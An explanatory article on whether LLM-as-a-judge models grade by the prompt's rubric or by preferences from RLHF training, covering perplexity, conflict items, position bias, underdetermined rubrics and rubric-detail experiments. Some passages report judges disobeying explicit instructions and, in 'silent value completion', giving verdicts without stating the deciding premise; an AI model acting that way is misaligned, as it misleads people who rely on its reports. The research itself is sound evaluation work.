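# Do RLHF-trained judges score text by the prompt or by their training preferences, and how can one test it?

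## What a judge's score can depend on, and why agreement with people does not show which

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to grade text. Companies and researchers use judges to score chatbot answers, rank competing models and flag messages that break a safety policy, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported its best-known result, that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human choices between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

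GPT-4 could have reached that 80% by applying the grading instructions in its prompt. It could also have relied on preferences from its training that resemble people's. The second explanation is plausible because developers train most chat models on human preferences, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answer people chose. Zheng and colleagues credited RLHF for the "strong human alignment" of their judges, and Wolfe, in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, writes that the agreement "should come as no surprise" for the same reason. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) asked in *Evaluating the Evaluator* whether judges grade by their instructions or by a preference for text like their own fine-tuning data.

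### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The prompt contains the text to grade and instructions that name one or more criteria, such as coherence or accuracy. These written criteria make up a rubric, which often includes a description of what earns each score. The prompt usually also contains the question that the text answers, and sometimes a reference answer that serves as the standard of correctness.

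A judge can score one text, say from 1 to 5. It can compare two texts and pick the better one, or declare a tie. It can also pass or fail a text on each item of a checklist (such as "the summary names the date of the ruling"), and a program then adds up the passes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such yes-or-no rubrics "atomic". Each item records whether something holds, not to what degree.

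The judging format affects which errors can occur. Comparing texts two at a time takes many calls, since ten models make 45 pairs for every question. It also allows a position effect, where the verdict changes only because the answers appear in a different order. Scoring texts one at a time removes this effect, but the scale has no fixed reference point, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to change more than pairwise choices when someone replaces the judge model. Checklists leave less room for the judge's general preferences, at least when the items are concrete, but an item such as "The answer is clear: yes or no" still depends mostly on preference.

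### How a taste for certain text can get into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the weights in stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, during which the model learns to predict what comes next in ordinary documents. The model then goes through instruction tuning, where it learns from requests paired with good answers. After that, in preference training, it learns from comparisons in which one answer is marked as better and another as worse.

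The classic method for that last stage comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Olmo 3's developers used DPO and then added a round of reinforcement learning.

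The taste a model learns from RLHF is that of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

All of this concerns what a model writes, but it bears on grading because the model uses the same weights for both. After a prompt that ends in "Score:", the model computes probabilities for "3", "4" and "5" as it would for any other continuation. So a change to the weights that makes some kinds of text more likely may also make high marks for that text more likely. This is a hypothesis that needs testing on the judge in question, because a model could learn to write long answers and still grade them by the rubric.

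The most familiar preference that a judge may acquire in training is for longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues built many of their preference pairs by taking the better answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the worse one from a small model (Qwen3 0.6B), and large models write longer answers. They drew other pairs from the verdicts of a GPT judge, which also tended to favour longer answers. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. To counter this, they dropped chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

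Judges show something similar. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. No sensible rubric would reward this padding, but these are old models, and the experiment does not show where the preference for it came from.

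### Perplexity and correlation

Testing for a taste requires some measure of how much a model favours a text when nobody has asked it to grade anything. Call this a prompt-free score. The usual one is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

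where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower means more expected.

For example, a model might read "The train was late" as four tokens, one per word, and give them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. Its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely words at each step. If the last word were "jealous" instead, with a probability of 1/1024, the product would fall to 1/65,536 and the perplexity would quadruple to 16.

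For an answer to a question, it is natural to compute the probabilities given the question, as Murugadoss and colleagues did. Low perplexity does not show that the text is good, since dull or repetitive text is also easy to predict. Perplexity also reflects all of the model's training, from pretraining onwards, so it cannot alone isolate the effect of preference training.

Human agreement, meaning how closely a judge's scores or choices match those of human raters, needs a measure too. For choices between two answers, a simple percentage will do. For scores, researchers often report the Pearson correlation. With judge scores $x_i$, human scores $y_i$ and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

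$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. If the judge gives four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 while people give them 2, 1, 4 and 3, the top line comes to 3 and the bottom line to 5, so $r$ is 0.6. If the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 where people give 1, 2, 3 and 4, $r$ is a perfect 1, although the judge is a point too generous every time. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and is blind to a constant gap between them. (Perplexity runs the other way from quality scores, so a good match there shows up as a negative $r$ unless one flips the sign.)

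### Why human agreement cannot separate the two

A judge's verdict depends on the prompt, the text being judged and the judge's weights. Agreement with people measures only whether the verdict matches theirs. When the rubric in the prompt and the judge's training preferences favour the same answer, the verdict is the same whichever produced it, so agreement cannot show which one did.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of them, the answer that is better under the prompt's rubric is also the one the judge's training favours. The other 20 are conflict items, where the rubric and the training preference favour different answers. Here are three imaginary judges, with the number of pairs on which each reaches the rubric's verdict.

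| Judge | 80 pairs where rubric and training preference coincide | 20 conflict items | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rubric and always follows its training preference | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows the rubric but errs on one pair in five | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Picks at random | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The judge that ignores the rubric and the judge that follows it with some mistakes both agree with the rubric 80 times, so total agreement does not distinguish them. Let $a$ be the share of the 80 ordinary pairs that a judge gets right and $f$ the share of the 20 conflict items. Total agreement is then $0.8a + 0.2f$. This can equal 0.8 for any $f$ from 0 to 1, with $a$ falling from 1 to 0.75 as $f$ rises. An agreement of 80% on this test set is therefore compatible with a judge following the rubric on all of the conflict items, none of them, or any share in between.

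The example so far assumes that human raters follow the rubric. If they instead share the judge's preference and choose the longer or friendlier answer in all 20 conflict items, the judge that ignores the rubric agrees with them on all 100 items, while a judge that applies the rubric without error agrees on only 80. Choosing the judge that agrees more often with people would then select the wrong one.

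A rubric and a judge's trained preferences probably coincide most of the time, because people write rubrics that reward clear, correct, harmless text, and preference training pushes models the same way. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) say that because most grading schemes match what a model would learn in training, nobody can yet tell whether verdicts reflect the instructions or the training. They tested 13 judges on whether user requests were safe, and deleting the definition of "safe" from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. *Judging the Judges* (2024) similarly reports that strong models (GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models) agreed well with people when checking answers to questions, even without specific instructions.

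If a judge does equally well without the rubric, the rubric was unnecessary for those items, but the judge might still not follow a rubric that departed from its habits. Only conflict items, where the rubric and those habits favor different verdicts, can test this. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides an early set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other departs from it but may look better, for example by having a more engaging tone. Alloula and colleagues made their conflict items by rewriting the safety definition. On their multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%, a gap that their accuracy on the standard definition did not reveal.

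A test needs many conflict items. With only 20, a judge that follows the rubric half the time can, by chance, follow it on anywhere from 6 to 14 of them. An ordinary benchmark with a few conflict items is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge follows the rubric, even if someone analyzes those items separately.

### Three possible findings

A judge's verdicts can follow the prompt, its training preferences, or neither. When they follow neither, they may depend on which answer comes first, on a tendency to give certain scores (such as 4 out of 5 for nearly everything), or on chance.

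Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When they also swapped the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", much of Claude-v1's preference followed the label A. Order and labels are unrelated to the rubric and to the quality of the answers.

Newer judges do better but are still inconsistent. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 failed to hold a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all the candidate answers came from one model and differed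 little. On complex tasks, human raters were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs. Wavering between near-equal answers is therefore fairly human, but it is a real fault for a judge to waver when one answer plainly breaks the rubric.

Position effects may well come from training. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the models' left-to-right design. Position effects should still be treated separately from training preferences, which are tendencies to favour certain text, because a judge that picks whichever answer comes first does so regardless of its content.

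This third possibility makes scores in the middle of the scale hard to interpret. A judge that sides with the rubric on 10 of 20 conflict items might be weighing the rubric against its training preferences. It could equally be choosing the first answer every time, in a set where the rubric favors the first answer in half the items. Swapping the order of the answers distinguishes the two, because a judge that always chooses the first answer will switch its choice on every pair.

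### What "training" covers

Even if a test shows that a judge's score depends more on its weights than on the prompt, the score could reflect at least three influences from the weights. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a tidy, confident paragraph on why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The score may reflect familiarity, because the paragraph resembles thousands of encyclopedia entries in the pretraining data. It may reflect preference training, because the paragraph has the layout and tone that contractors liked. The paragraph is also true, and the score may reflect knowledge of that fact stored in the weights.

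A judge's tendency to favor familiar text, the preferences it acquires in training, and its factual knowledge call for different remedies and tests. A model could favor familiar text without any preference training, and perplexity is a natural way to look for this tendency. Finding what preference training added requires comparing the same model before and after that stage. Users often want a judge to use its factual knowledge, because it has no other basis for assessing accuracy when there is no reference answer. That knowledge becomes a problem when it is wrong or out of date, or when the prompt supplies a reference answer that contradicts it.

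A judge does not always use the knowledge in its weights when it grades. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both answer orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers it was grading. The prompt greatly changed the verdicts here, which is evidence that judges do not grade only from memory.

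Alloula and colleagues' model of a safety judge similarly separates the judge's prior assumptions about what a message means from its prior assumptions about which verdict such a message deserves. They suggest that pretraining mostly supplies the first and safety training the second. Judges that made good use of a new explanation of an unfamiliar term were not reliably the ones that adapted to a new safety definition. A single score for how closely a judge follows its prompt would probably hide the difference between these two abilities.

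### What hangs on the answer

Whether a judge follows its prompt or its training preferences determines whether writing a rubric is worth the effort for someone who wants to apply an unusual standard. For example, a hospital may want blunt, short replies, and a newspaper may need to allow descriptions of violence. If the judge follows its training preferences instead of the rubric, the scores will look normal but measure something else. Alloula and colleagues warn that people who mean to apply their own safety policy will end up applying that of a frontier lab. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a similar failure with ordinary writing criteria, where judges rely on their own reading of a criterion and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

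Rankings of models carry the same risk. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores will rank wordy models above concise ones, and developers who want a higher rank will make their models write more. Few users do even basic checks for such problems. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies using a judge explicitly compared it with human judgment.

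What a judge's score depends on probably matters most when the score is used as a training reward. During the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a judge, Qwen3 32B, score each answer to a general chat request between 0 and 1, with no reference answer for open-ended requests. Training then adjusted Olmo 3's weights to earn higher scores. Any preferences Qwen3 32B had acquired in its own training could therefore pass into Olmo 3, and then into the scores Olmo 3 gives when someone uses it as a judge.

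## Check first whether the rubric settles the score

A rubric does not always determine which answer should win. Suppose it lists accuracy, completeness and brevity without ranking them, and a judge compares two accurate answers, one more complete and the other shorter. To pick a winner, the judge must rely on something outside the prompt, possibly a preference from its training. Neither choice would violate the rubric. Anyone who counts such verdicts as violations will overestimate how often training overrides the prompt, so it makes sense to find these comparisons before running any other test.

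### A test for whether the rubric picks a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a formal version of this check. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be the difference between the two answers' scores: positive if answer A does better, negative if answer B does, and zero if they are level. A weighting gives each criterion a weight $w_k$ of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The overall gap between the answers is then $\sum_k w_k x_k$. Most rubrics allow many weightings, which form a set $W$. Answer A wins only if the gap is positive under all of them:

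$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

Answer B wins only if the largest possible gap is negative. In every other case the rubric leaves the winner open.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes two ways to travel and what they cost, while answer B briefly recommends one. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and no weights.

| Criterion | A | B | Difference | One weighting | Another weighting |
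|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says what the trip costs | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single way | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the weights in the fifth column, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. With the weights in the last column, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.70. The rubric permits both sets of weights, so A's score minus B's can be anywhere from +0.40 to −0.40, and the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better.

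If a tester knows only that every criterion has some weight, an answer wins when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Tighter limits on the weights settle more cases. Suppose there are four criteria and each must have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that is ahead on three and behind on one always wins, because even if the fourth criterion has a weight of 0.40, the other three total 0.60. An answer that is ahead on two, behind on one and level on the last may only tie, because the two it leads on could total 0.40 and the one it trails on could also have a weight of 0.40.

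The formula assumes that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. A rubric with a veto, such as "any answer with a factual error loses", needs a separate rule but may settle the item just as firmly.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test how judges choose when the rubric does not settle the winner. It contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks, with five pass-or-fail criteria covering correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program wrote the answers and checked them against each criterion, so the scores are not in dispute. In one pair, both answers correctly give 66 as larger than 11, but one runs over the word limit and the other omits a required check.

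In 2,566 of the pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and in 289 the answers tie on every criterion. In the other 1,345, each answer is better on at least one criterion. Pan and colleagues call these pairs "conflicts", but "trade-off pairs" is a clearer name, because the criteria alone favor neither answer and so the pairs are not conflict items.

In the main experiment, the judges saw a list of five entries, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", and a rule for turning it into a verdict, without the answers themselves. Under the rule, they had to return "underdetermined" for every trade-off pair and could not invent weights or go by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, tested with reasoning switched off, all gave the right verdict on every pair that was not a trade-off. On the trade-off pairs, the share of cases in which they still chose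 a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

These verdicts disobeyed the prompt, which told the judges not to give one. When Pan and colleagues instead asked only which answer was better overall, the same models chose a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 trade-off pairs, but doing so didn't violate that prompt.

Most of the forbidden choices were also unstable. Pan and colleagues ran each pair again with A and B swapped, and only 577 choices, about a quarter of those made in the original order, went to the same answer both times. GLM-4-9B picked A in both runs on 766 pairs, so it chose a different answer each time. This resembles the position and label effects that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. But all 577 stable choices went to the answer ahead on more criteria, which matches the majority rule the prompt had forbidden. In the 518 pairs where neither answer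 was ahead on more criteria, no model made a stable choice.

Reasoning removed almost all of these errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on, using every possible trade-off pattern of five criteria, and found 2 forbidden winners in 9,720 judgments. In one, Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B noted that the criteria split four to one and then went with the majority. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B chose a winner 79% of the time when the prompt listed the entries in words and 8% of the time when it set them out in a table. So many of the errors were probably slips in applying the rule, and did not reflect a firm commitment to majority voting. (Whether reasoning also makes a judge obey a reference answer that contradicts its knowledge is a separate question.)

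Reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the prompt leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning on, the full text of 200 trade-off pairs in both orders. With the rule in the prompt, it chose no winner in any of the 400 cases. Without the rule, it chose a winner in 176, although it was free to answer "underdetermined" and its own comparison of the criteria was split every time. In 119 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it did not state the premise that decided the matter. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". It is easy to miss, because the output looks like an ordinary application of the rubric. (The required output format also changed between the two prompts, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.)

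### Is majority voting a training preference?

The five-entry lists contained no answers for a judge to like or dislike, and they did not name the criteria, so a judge could not favor correctness over brevity. The prompt forbade majority voting, so the habit of using it must come from the weights in some way, but it looks more like a default way of counting than a preference.

People count in much the same way, which psychologists call tallying. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) defines tallying as choosing the option that wins on more features and guessing when the count is tied. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports that people weight attributes equally when they know which direction is better on each attribute but not which matters most. A rubric without weights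 likewise specifies what is better on each criterion but not which criterion matters most.

GPT-6.1-sol also seems to have counted criteria, even when given the answers and the names of the criteria. It chose a winner in 5% of cases when one criterion favored each answer, 66% when the split was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. Whenever more criteria favored one answer and it chose a winner, it chose that answer. Of the 52 premises it did state, 33 were some form of counting.

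But these were artificial tasks whose criteria mattered little to anyone. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models make choices that involved trade-offs between four qualities, for example between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A statistical model that gave each quality its own weight predicted 80% of new choices, and a rule that only counted qualities was 17% less accurate. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the label, border thickness was the main influence on only about 1% of choices. So the models did more than count qualities when those qualities were meaningful.

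Judges comparing real chatbot answers give different weights to the same attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with severe position effects). In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful.

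Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's overall choices. The estimates were consistent within each judge, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.91, but the correlation between judges was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. An earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), gave judges five explicit criteria and found that their overall scores tracked their style scores but only weakly tracked their conciseness scores, though the criteria overlap.

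A stable set of weights that a judge applies to every prompt is much closer to a training preference than counting is. But neither study compared a model before and after preference training, so the weights may have another source. People have such weights too. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs for Cao and colleagues agreed on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of the overall choices.

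Under an unweighted rubric, a verdict that agrees with most of the criteria is therefore weak evidence of a training preference. Better evidence would be a judge that repeatedly follows one criterion, such as friendliness, when most of the others support a different verdict.

### What the raters knew and the rubric omits

A rubric can also be incomplete on a single criterion. Human raters often have training, examples or habits that aren't written in the rubric, so a judge that has only the rubric may disagree with them without ignoring anything in its prompt.

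*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found signs of this in seven sets of texts that people had scored, mostly on scales with several levels. The study compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six, the three language models and one decision model, Jev, gave lower average scores than people did.

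The gap was largest for essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. The rubric described level 3 in grammar as "Some errors in grammar and usage" and level 5 as native-like. Trained raters knew how many errors such students usually make, but the judges lacked this information. Jev and the language models scored grammar one to two levels too low on average and matched the human label on at most 19% of essays, while the raters matched each other on about 50%. Yet over all the traits, Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, so a correlation would have hidden most of the problem.

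In another case, judges used the same description of an "engaging" reply to score two sets of conversations. They scored up to 0.3 levels below the human raters on the first set and 0.7 to 1.0 levels below them on the second, where the raters gave the top level far more often. Adding one level to every judge score greatly improved agreement on the second set but worsened it on the first. The raters had apparently compared each reply with others in the same set, which the judges never saw.

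Sometimes the raters departed from the rubric's wording altogether. One criterion asked whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but for 18 replies no fact had been supplied. The raters passed all 18, while each language-model judge failed 12 or 13 of them. On these replies, the judges that followed the rubric more literally agreed less with the raters.

Rao and Callison-Burch inferred these conventions from the judges' errors and did not test them. The judges may instead share a tendency to avoid top marks, which would come from their weights rather than a gap in the prompt. But Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, received the same essay rubric and matched the human labels about as often as the raters matched each other. Nothing known about its training explains this. Giving the rubric to untrained people would help separate the two explanations. If they also score the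 essays a level too low, the rubric is missing something. If they match the trained raters, the judges' training becomes the likelier cause.

### How to repair these items or set them aside

The simplest fix is to state the trade-off in the prompt, for example "accuracy comes first, and between equally accurate answers the shorter one wins". Specifying equal weights also works, and makes majority voting across the criteria an explicit rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when testing whether a judge follows the prompt, because the stated rule becomes the standard. It matters more if the verdicts should match people's. Pan and colleagues limited each criterion's weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 in 30,425 human comparisons on four criteria. This raised the share with a settled winner from 78.0% to 80.5%, but the winner differed from people's overall choice in 3.9% of the newly settled cases,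 compared with 0.9% of those already settled.

People who cannot state their weights can supply example choices instead. Pan and colleagues collected up to four trade-off choices from each of 80 raters. These choices settled 110 more comparisons, but where the rater had a clear preference, the result contradicted it 15% of the time. This approach can work better with more data. Cao and colleagues fitted attribute weights to existing labels and raised their judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But a program then combines the judge's attribute comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether the judge itself would follow the weights.

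*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gets its weights from a language model that compares the criteria two at a time. If the model's preference changes when the two criteria are swapped, the method treats them as equally important. These weights may produce sensible scores, but they are a bad basis for an obedience test. If the model shares the judge's preferences, the rubric will contain them too, and the judge will seem to obey the rubric even if it is following its own preferences.

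Vague wording needs a different fix. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points to an OpenAI rubric for political bias that uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to choose an interpretation. A rubric writer can define such terms, include the raters' own instructions, and add a scored example for each level. Describing features that a reader can see in the text also helps. In the essay test, Jev and the language models came closest to the raters on cohesion, where the levels mention features such as transitional words, and were furthest from them on grammar, where the levels differ only in words like "some" and "many".

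When more than one verdict is still reasonable, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting people and judges mark every acceptable option, or adding a "maybe". In its test on toxic comments, the usual method of forcing one choice selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the best alternative.

To sort the items, a tester should score each criterion separately and let a program apply the rule. The safest criteria are those that a program can check or on which several raters agree. The judge should also report its own criterion scores, because it may score the answers differently. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers that four raters had all scored as trade-offs and told GPT-6.1-sol to withhold a verdict on any trade-off. The model still chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16,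 it had scored the one answer higher on at least one criterion and lower on none, so it had followed the rule but disagreed with the raters about the answers.

Items whose score the rubric leaves open belong in a separate group. They can show how a judge fills gaps in the rubric, but not whether it follows the prompt. The prompt requires a particular verdict on the other items, so only with those can a tester reverse a criterion and expect the verdict to reverse too.

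## Add instructions step by step, and compare with no instructions

Once the unsettled items are removed, the easiest test is to vary how much of the rubric the judge sees. Suppose people have scored some stories by a written rubric. If the judge follows that rubric, its scores should agree more with the human scores as its prompt includes more of the rubric. If it grades by a preference from training, the extra instructions should improve agreement little, and a score that uses no prompt, such as perplexity, might match the human scores about as well as the judge does.

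Murugadoss and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, ran this test in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. They found that detailed instructions helped only a little on average, and that perplexity sometimes matched human ratings better than the judge's own scores did. These results could come from judges that grade by their own preferences, but also from judges that follow instructions and already know what "fluent" means.

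### Four amounts of instruction

The test had four settings. For a set of stories that people had rated for "logicality", the model received the following.

| Setting | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The task and the story, with no request to grade anything |
| Generic prompt | A request to rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good) |
| Named criterion | The same scale, the single word "logicality" in place of a rubric, and an instruction to base the score on it |
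| Full rubric | A definition (how far the story agrees with common sense) and a description of each score, from a story full of absurdities at 1 to one that makes complete sense at 5 |

None of the prompts contained a reference answer. Every setting used the same human scores, each for one criterion, so with the generic prompt the judge answered a different question from the raters. Naming the criterion corrects this, and the full rubric only explains that criterion.

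The texts came from eight public datasets with human ratings. Three contain summaries: SummEval (of news), OpinSummEval (of reviews) and InstruSum (of news, written to specific instructions). TopicalChat contains conversations, Hanna and TheNextChapter contain stories, Roscoe contains step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, and Flask covers a mix of knowledge and problem-solving tasks. Together they have 34 criteria, which Murugadoss and colleagues sorted into four groups: content (presentation, such as fluency), engagement (such as empathy and surprise), integrity (consistency and logic) and relevance (how well the answer fits the task). The groups overlap somewhat, since readable text is also more engaging.

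The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 Medium and Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for grading. According to the longer preprint, each judge scored every text 20 times with a little randomness, and the team averaged the scores. A judge whose scores vary between 3 and 4 might average 3.4, while a single score would not show this variation. The team then computed the Pearson correlation between these averages and the human scores.

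### What the extra instructions bought

These are the correlations for each judge, averaged over the criteria. (Higher is better in every column, including the one for perplexity.)

| Judge | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
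| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Averaged over the six judges that received all three prompts, the correlation rose from 0.304 with no instructions to 0.341 with the name of the criterion and 0.358 with the full rubric, which adds a definition and five score descriptions. The name therefore added about twice as much as the rest of the rubric. GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the name and 0.001 from the rest. Llama 3 8B gained from both, while Mistral gained nothing from the name and 0.052 from the rest. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone.

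The criterion's name is itself an instruction, though, and often just one word. If GPT-4 Turbo had ignored the prompt and scored every text by its general preferences, adding the name would not have changed the scores. The figures are therefore mild evidence that the prompt influences the scores, at least until the prompt specifies which quality to grade.

The full rubric helped most on unusual criteria and on reasoning. On TheNextChapter, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. It rose from 0.232 to 0.318 on Hanna, the other set of stories, and from 0.294 to 0.392 on the reasoning problems in Roscoe, but barely changed on TopicalChat (0.421 to 0.426). Among the four groups of criteria, engagement gained the most. A judge can probably guess what raters mean by "fluency", but "relatedness" in a story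 is harder to guess.

Averages over many criteria hide changes in opposite directions. Naming the criterion "insightfulness" raised the correlation from 0.327 to 0.444, but adding the full rubric lowered it to 0.339. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.749 with the name and to 0.928 with the full rubric. For groundedness, which is whether a reply is based on the information supplied, the full rubric lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation from 0.365 to 0.318 but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.242 to 0.274.

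### How well perplexity competed

With Mistral, perplexity (0.324) matched the human scores better than any prompt did (0.311 at best). It also beat Prometheus 2 with its full rubric. With the two Llama models and Phi-3, the full rubric beat perplexity. So perplexity compared well with a weak judge or a bare prompt, but less well with a good judge using a rubric.

The criterion matters more than the judge here. For fluency, perplexity reached a correlation of 0.430 and the prompts about 0.31. That makes sense, because fluent text has ordinary grammar and word order, which are easy to predict. For groundedness, perplexity had little or no correlation: 0.007 with Llama 3 8B, 0.011 with Phi-3, 0.084 with Llama 3 70B and 0.108 with Mistral. Llama 3 70B reached 0.301 with the generic prompt. A reply can be natural English without using the facts it was supposed to draw on.

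Comparisons within one judge are the safest. The study has no perplexity figures for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI did not let users see the probabilities its models gave to a supplied text. The averages by dataset and by criterion therefore seem to compare the open models' perplexity with the prompted scores of a larger group that includes GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge.

Two of the published figures need a closer look. The first is the correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings of harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that it reflects how strongly fine-tuning discourages harmful text, but a tiny sample is a much more likely explanation than a perfect measure of harmlessness. Perplexity varies continuously and human raters use a few whole numbers, so a perfect correlation would require every text with the same rating to have the same perplexity.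 That is close to impossible in a sample of any real size. With only two texts, however, the correlation is perfect whenever perplexity ranks them correctly, because two points always lie on a straight line.

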